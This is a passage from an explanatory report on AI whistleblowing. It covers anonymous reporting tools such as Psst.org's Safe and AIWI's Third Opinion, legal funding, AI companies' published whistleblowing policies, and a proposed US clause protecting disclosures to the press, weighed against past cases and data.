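An insider who waits for a match may never get one. At a company with thousands of staff, a colleague with the same worry may never have heard of Psst.org, or may describe the problem under a different heading. Waiting is reasonable for concerns about a pattern of behaviour, such as repeated pressure to shorten safety tests. But it could be a serious mistake if the company plans to release a dangerous model next week, and an insider should then ask for a lawyer at once.

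Reporting together also gives insiders less cover in a small team. If only four people know the result of a test and two of them disclose it jointly, the company has only four suspects. Companies have other ways to narrow the list. AIWI describes how OpenAI, trying to trace a leak, built a version of ChatGPT that could compare published reporting with internal emails, documents and Slack messages.

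Another weakness is that Psst.org's lawyers hold the key to the encrypted deposits. Legal privilege should protect the contents, but an opponent could sue to obtain the key, and privilege is little use against someone who ignores the law. Gibson acknowledges these limits and argues that the status quo is riskier.

In 2025 Psst.org worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on prototypes that would reduce the need to trust the lawyers. Nora Trapp, who wrote the lab's account of the project, describes three ways for a depositor to prove that they belong to a company without giving their name:

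- **Office network.** Large companies use known blocks of internet addresses. The insider connects from the company's network, and the system disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Psst.org sees the address and issues a signed token confirming that someone inside the company made contact.
- **Existing accounts.** Sites such as LinkedIn may already have verified a person's work email address. A browser extension produces cryptographic proof of this while hiding the name and full address. Former employees can use it if they verified the address before leaving.
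- **A harmless email.** The tool generates a random grocery list, which the insider sends from their work account to their personal one. The company's mail server automatically signs outgoing messages, and the signature together with the list shows that the sender controls a company address.

The network method works poorly for small organisations, which often lack their own address blocks. At large companies, visitors may use the network too. The method also requires insiders to make contact over a work network, which Psst.org otherwise warns against. The email method leaves a message on the company's server, though an innocuous one.

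The lab's matching system would keep even Psst.org's lawyers from reading a report early. The insider's device encrypts the report so only the chosen recipient can decrypt it, then splits it into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Each report carries a label for the company and the subject, and the servers release their fragments when enough reports share a label. The recipient needs fragments from only a set number of servers to rebuild the report, so one faulty or dishonest server cannot block it.

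That would largely remove the risk of a lawyer or a hacker opening a lone report, but it would also prevent anyone from noticing that the report describes an immediate danger. The present Safe lets a lawyer step in, but insiders have to trust the lawyer.

Neither version fully prevents false matches. A manager who suspected that someone had made a deposit could submit a similar concern, prove that they worked at the company, and agree to be put in touch. Psst.org's lawyers would have to catch this before introducing the two, because proof of employment doesn't show why someone submitted a concern.

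### Third Opinion

Third Opinion is a free service for insiders who want to know whether their worry is justified. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched it in December 2024. In OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), co-founder Max Nebl said that each user "retains all the power of how to proceed" after hearing from experts.

An insider first submits a question to Third Opinion over Tor and receives a code for logging back in. The question contains no confidential information and does not reveal the person or the company. Staff then arrange an anonymous call to refine the question and discuss which independent experts should answer it. The insider can propose experts and reject others. Experts see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential. They answer through the same system, where the insider can ask follow-up questions.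 The service deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* illustrates this with Tom, an invented employee whose company does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. Third Opinion's staff help him ask instead what should determine whether a company publishes them, and what other leading developers have done. After about three weeks, he has answers from several researchers and uses them to argue for a change inside the company, without becoming a whistleblower.

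Attorney–client privilege does not cover Third Opinion's conversations, so a court could in principle order AIWI to hand over any it has not yet deleted. This is a good reason for insiders to leave confidential information out of their questions. Those who need to share confidential facts can ask AIWI to refer them to an organisation that offers privileged advice.

The ban on confidential details also limits what the experts can say. In the earlier example, an employee finds a gap in a cybersecurity test that would let the model reach outside systems. They could ask how thoroughly such tests should be isolated, but they could not describe the gap. The answer might take weeks, and the company might have run the test by then. A lawyer would suit that employee better. AIWI notes that lawyers can consult technical experts under privilege, and that would allow a far more specific question.

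Third Opinion works best for less urgent questions about what is normal or acceptable in the industry. If it had existed in early 2024, OpenAI staff could have asked whether exit agreements usually put vested equity at risk. The service does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used it, so it is hard to tell how well it works in practice.

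### Help with legal costs

Even with good advice, an insider may not be able to afford a legal case. AIWI puts typical legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000 and lists three organisations that make grants to AI whistleblowers. All three also offer free, privileged advice and an anonymous first consultation, and can fund future costs.

LASST, which specialises in AI safety, pays for outside lawyers and other costs of legal proceedings, but only on US legal issues. Psst.org and The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group where Gibson used to work, accept cases from anywhere. They can also pay for security, mental health care and living expenses during proceedings, although Psst.org offers only limited help with outside lawyers' fees. Each group awards grants case by case, so an insider cannot count on one when deciding whether to speak.

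AIWI recommends approaching one organisation at a time unless the matter is urgent, because every extra person who knows about a case increases the risk of exposure. A fund that can cover only part of the cost may be able to bring in another fund.

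## Company policies and the case for protecting public disclosure: the AI Whistleblower Initiative's proposals

Even insiders who take legal advice early usually raise the problem inside the company before going elsewhere. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had reported internally first, and AIWI expects AI insiders to do the same. It has therefore pressed AI companies to show how they handle internal reports. It has also asked Congress to protect some insiders who go to the press, which the AIWPA would not do.

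### The Publish Your Policies campaign

AIWI launched Publish Your Policies on 30 July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. AIWI addressed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The minimum demand, Level 1, is that a company publish the full text of its whistleblowing policy, including whom it protects, what they can report, who investigates, how long that takes and which outside authorities staff may approach. For Level 2, AIWI asks for results, such as the number of reports received and resolved, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company.

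More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign. AIWI's list of supporters includes the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and Psst.org, but not Whistleblower Aid, which seems to have taken no public position on the campaign.

All six companies had already disclosed that they had some kind of policy, but AIWI objects that outsiders can't judge a policy they haven't seen. A hotline might send reports to an independent committee or to the executive whose decision is in question, and an employee can't tell which from a general promise not to retaliate. Asking about the policies can also feel risky to employees. One insider told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed,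 so it is hard to know how common these worries are.

AIWI also argues that companies risk little by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because these policies describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro already publish theirs.

A company policy can also create rights that the law doesn't. In *Call on AI Companies*, a forum post from the day after the launch, AIWI told a reader that the law would not protect an employee who reported a breach of their company's own safety framework. The employee would be protected only if the company's policy covered such reports and let them enforce it in court. California's SB 53 has since turned some of these voluntary commitments into legal duties.

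One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer about the letter for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct and breaches of law. Staff can report anonymously through an outside software provider. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him.

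Both are senior executives. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends that internal channels be independent of executive management and the legal team, ideally under the board's control. Anthropic's arrangement falls short of that. But Anthropic promised internal and external reviews of how well the system works, and AIWI knew of no other leading AI company that had done so.

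OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the first version, reviewed by several outside experts including Psst.org's Jennifer Gibson. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new text at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the critique.

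OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. The company's compliance, employee relations or security teams investigate credible allegations of misconduct, often with human resources. They aim to acknowledge an allegation within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults relevant experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. An employee who reports a danger that managers understood and accepted might learn only that the managers had considered it.

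AIWI's main remaining concern is whose interests the reviewers serve. Lawyers had a large role under the 2024 policy, and a company's lawyers must act for the company. The 2026 version gives the compliance team the central role but does not specify how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives, and it offers no appeal. The policy also leaves OpenAI free to claim attorney–client privilege over its internal discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence from an employee who later sued for retaliation.

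The National Whistleblower Center goes further and generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. The figure probably exaggerates the danger, because an employer can punish only the reports it knows about. Internal reporting also carries a legal risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not cover people who report only inside the company. AIWI still wants better internal channels.

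OpenAI's policy lets staff report to outside authorities, such as the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first, but it lists "media leaks" among its examples of misconduct. OpenAI (2026) gives national security as its reason for forbidding staff to reveal trade secrets, while acknowledging their right to make protected disclosures. National security is a good reason to guard a model's weights or a method for defeating its safeguards, but a much weaker reason to hide a memo showing that managers cut a safety test short.

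### The companies that have not followed

In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no policy or only fragments of one. None of the four appears to have released a complete policy since, and no company appears to have reached Level 2.

Meta is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and supports AIWI's campaign, published *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scores how easily people can find each company's policy. Meta received 8, OpenAI 10, Google 2 and xAI 0. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, calls the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director,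 from promoting her critical book about the company.

The institute's scores also illustrate AIWI's argument about unseen policies. Google's overall average in 2025 was 4.9, and OpenAI's was 4.8. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Google told the institute that only its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute relies partly on companies' survey answers, which outsiders can't check against unpublished policies.

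In 2026 the institute also urged three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, to establish and publicise a policy. It found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of them.

### The clause on public disclosure

A good internal policy still leaves the question of what an insider may do when the company and the government both fail to act. On 15 July 2026, among their amendments to the AIWPA, AIWI and CARMA proposed a clause for insiders who tell the press, other researchers or the general public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if they met any one of these conditions:

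- They had already reported to the company or an outside authority, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- They reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believed that reporting to the company or an authority would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The clause would not protect anyone who disclosed classified information.

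Gitau and colleagues argue that the current bill makes insiders choose between staying with official channels that have demonstrably failed and going public with no protection. They also present the clause as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely if their staff could warn the public when something went wrong.

They describe protection for direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in the United States, which overlooks federal employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the Transportation Security Administration had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to cancel overnight missions. The court held that no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure, so the agency could not deny him whistleblower protection on that ground. He relied on the same law that supplied the AIWPA's danger test. But the case did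 not involve a private company's trade secrets, so it is only a partial precedent for AI insiders.

AIWI's commitment to the clause is uncertain. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the amendments, published their guide for legislators in the same month. They acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but write that "we would not recommend it" because US law has no precedent for it. Neither document explains the difference. AIWI may see the clause as worth requesting in one particular bill but too ambitious for a general model.

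### How the European rule compares

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 already protects some public disclosures. According to OpenAI's summary in an appendix for its European staff, it protects them if an earlier report brought no appropriate action, the danger is imminent or manifest, or going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions closely resemble AIWI's.

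But the Directive is stricter about earlier reports. To meet its first condition, someone must have reported to an authority, either directly or after complaining to their employer. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. AIWI's clause would accept an internal report alone and leave courts to decide what a "reasonable period" is.

The difference is larger for people who fear retaliation. Under the Directive, they can go public without first reporting to the authority only if reporting to the authority is what would put them at risk. AIWI's wording refers to "internal or external channels", so a court could read it as protecting someone who went straight to a newspaper because they expected their manager to punish them, even though a regulator would have kept their name secret. Congress could fix this by requiring the insider to have good reason to avoid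 both channels.

The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law. AIWI's clause is deliberately broader and would also protect reports about the lawful dangers that the AIWPA covers.

The clause might not help the employee in the earlier example, who told a senator about a gap in a cybersecurity test and went to a reporter a few days later. A few days is probably too short to be a reasonable period, and a break-in at another company might not count as a danger to public safety or health. If the senator's office had done nothing for several months, the employee would have a much stronger claim.

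Even then, the company might sue, because the clause would forbid retaliation but leave trade-secret law unchanged. An insider with documents would also need immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, which Ganz and Koch recommend separately.

### The case for keeping the press outside the law

A dangerous detail cannot be withdrawn once a newspaper has printed it, whereas a regulator can keep a company's test results confidential. The exclusion for classified information helps only a little, because much of the dangerous knowledge inside an AI company is not classified. An insider might have the exact prompts that make a model help with a bioweapon, and the clause does not require them to leave those out. Requiring insiders to disclose no more than the warning needs would answer much of this objection. Whistleblower Aid took similar care when it redacted Haugen's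 documents.

Insiders can also be wrong. Someone who sees an alarming test result may not know that another team has already found a fix. The clause would protect insiders who make honest and reasonable mistakes, as whistleblower laws generally do, but a mistake published in a newspaper does more damage than one in a confidential complaint. A careful reporter will ask the company for comment but, unlike a regulator, can't compel it to answer.

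The most pressing objection may be political. The Information reports that AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have fought bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the ground that trade secrets might get out, although Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. A press clause would make that argument far more persuasive. If the AIWPA lost votes over the clause, insiders could also lose protection for reports to Congress and regulators.

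### When official channels fail

Supporters of the clause can reply that an official who receives a warning may do nothing with it. The SEC's whistleblower programme received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and has around 30 to 50 people to handle them, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). A prompt reply is also of little use if the agency has no authority over dangers that break no law. Ganz and Koch consider having an agency with the power to act as important as the protections themselves.

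Sometimes the government is involved in the conduct an employee wants to report. AIWI recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and that engineers at the company raised concerns internally. An engineer who reported this to the executive branch would have been complaining to the branch that made the request. The engineer could still have gone to Congress, but a lawmaker who favoured the Pentagon's position would have had little reason to pursue the complaint.

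Publicity can also work on conduct that regulators are slow to reach, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements.

These arguments best support the clause's first condition, which gives someone with authority a chance to act before the insider goes public. The case for protecting warnings of imminent danger is also strong, provided that the insider withholds technical details the public doesn't need. The futility condition is harder to defend as drafted, because many insiders could sincerely say that no agency has power over a danger that breaks no law. A broad reading would let them go to the press first in the cases that the AIWPA is mainly meant to bring to government.

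### What past cases can tell us about the channels

AIWI has collected the most relevant evidence on AI insiders. It searched for whistleblowing cases at AI and large technology companies, found more than 70, and had published 22 by March 2026. Six are about people who gave their names, including Haugen, and one of these covers Kokotajlo and the other Right to Warn signatories. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026.

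AIWI credits all six named cases with some effect on the company, though it counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect. Some cases led to more than scrutiny. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and the company later dropped the project. Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. The personal results also varied. Three of the six founded organisations, and Shane Jones still works at Microsoft, where he had objected to violent and sexual images from an AI tool. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains out of work.

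All six went public at some point, and at least five also approached regulators or lawmakers, so the effects of press coverage are hard to separate from those of government action. AIWI itself says it is unknown whether Kokotajlo's case is directly linked to later legislation.

All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. In another, an internal Meta document showed that the company had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. That story prompted 44 state attorneys general to write to AI companies and the Senate to open an investigation.

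AIWI relied on public information for these cases and did not ask the companies for their side. It concludes that in each anonymous case, internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Public reporting may not reveal enough about what each source tried first to support that conclusion.

Beri and Baker's study, from March 2026, looks beyond AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and about three-quarters are American. Where the record was incomplete, they give a range:

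| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | at least 83% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |

The movement from internal to external reports matches the experience of Transformer's reporter, who finds that sources usually come to the media only after trying everything else. This pattern suggests that many insiders would already meet AIWI's first condition.

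The study doesn't show whether the press is a better or worse route than a regulator, because Beri and Baker count both as external and don't compare results by channel. They also acknowledge that their sample contains only successful and mostly famous cases. Someone whose warning a newspaper or agency ignored probably wouldn't appear on either list. They recommend giving a government whistleblower office enough staff to process tips, a way to receive anonymous reports and the power to pay rewards.

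Press disclosures are much easier to count because a successful one ends in a published story. A successful report to a regulator may leave no public trace. The SEC keeps whistleblowers' names secret, an agency can open an investigation without revealing that a tip prompted it, and a company may quietly fix the problem before anyone outside hears of it. All 16 of AIWI's anonymous cases came through journalists, but this is weak evidence of how many AI insiders went to the government in the same period, or how they fared. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish anonymised figures on the reports they receive, the outcomes and the time taken, which would make a fair comparison possible.
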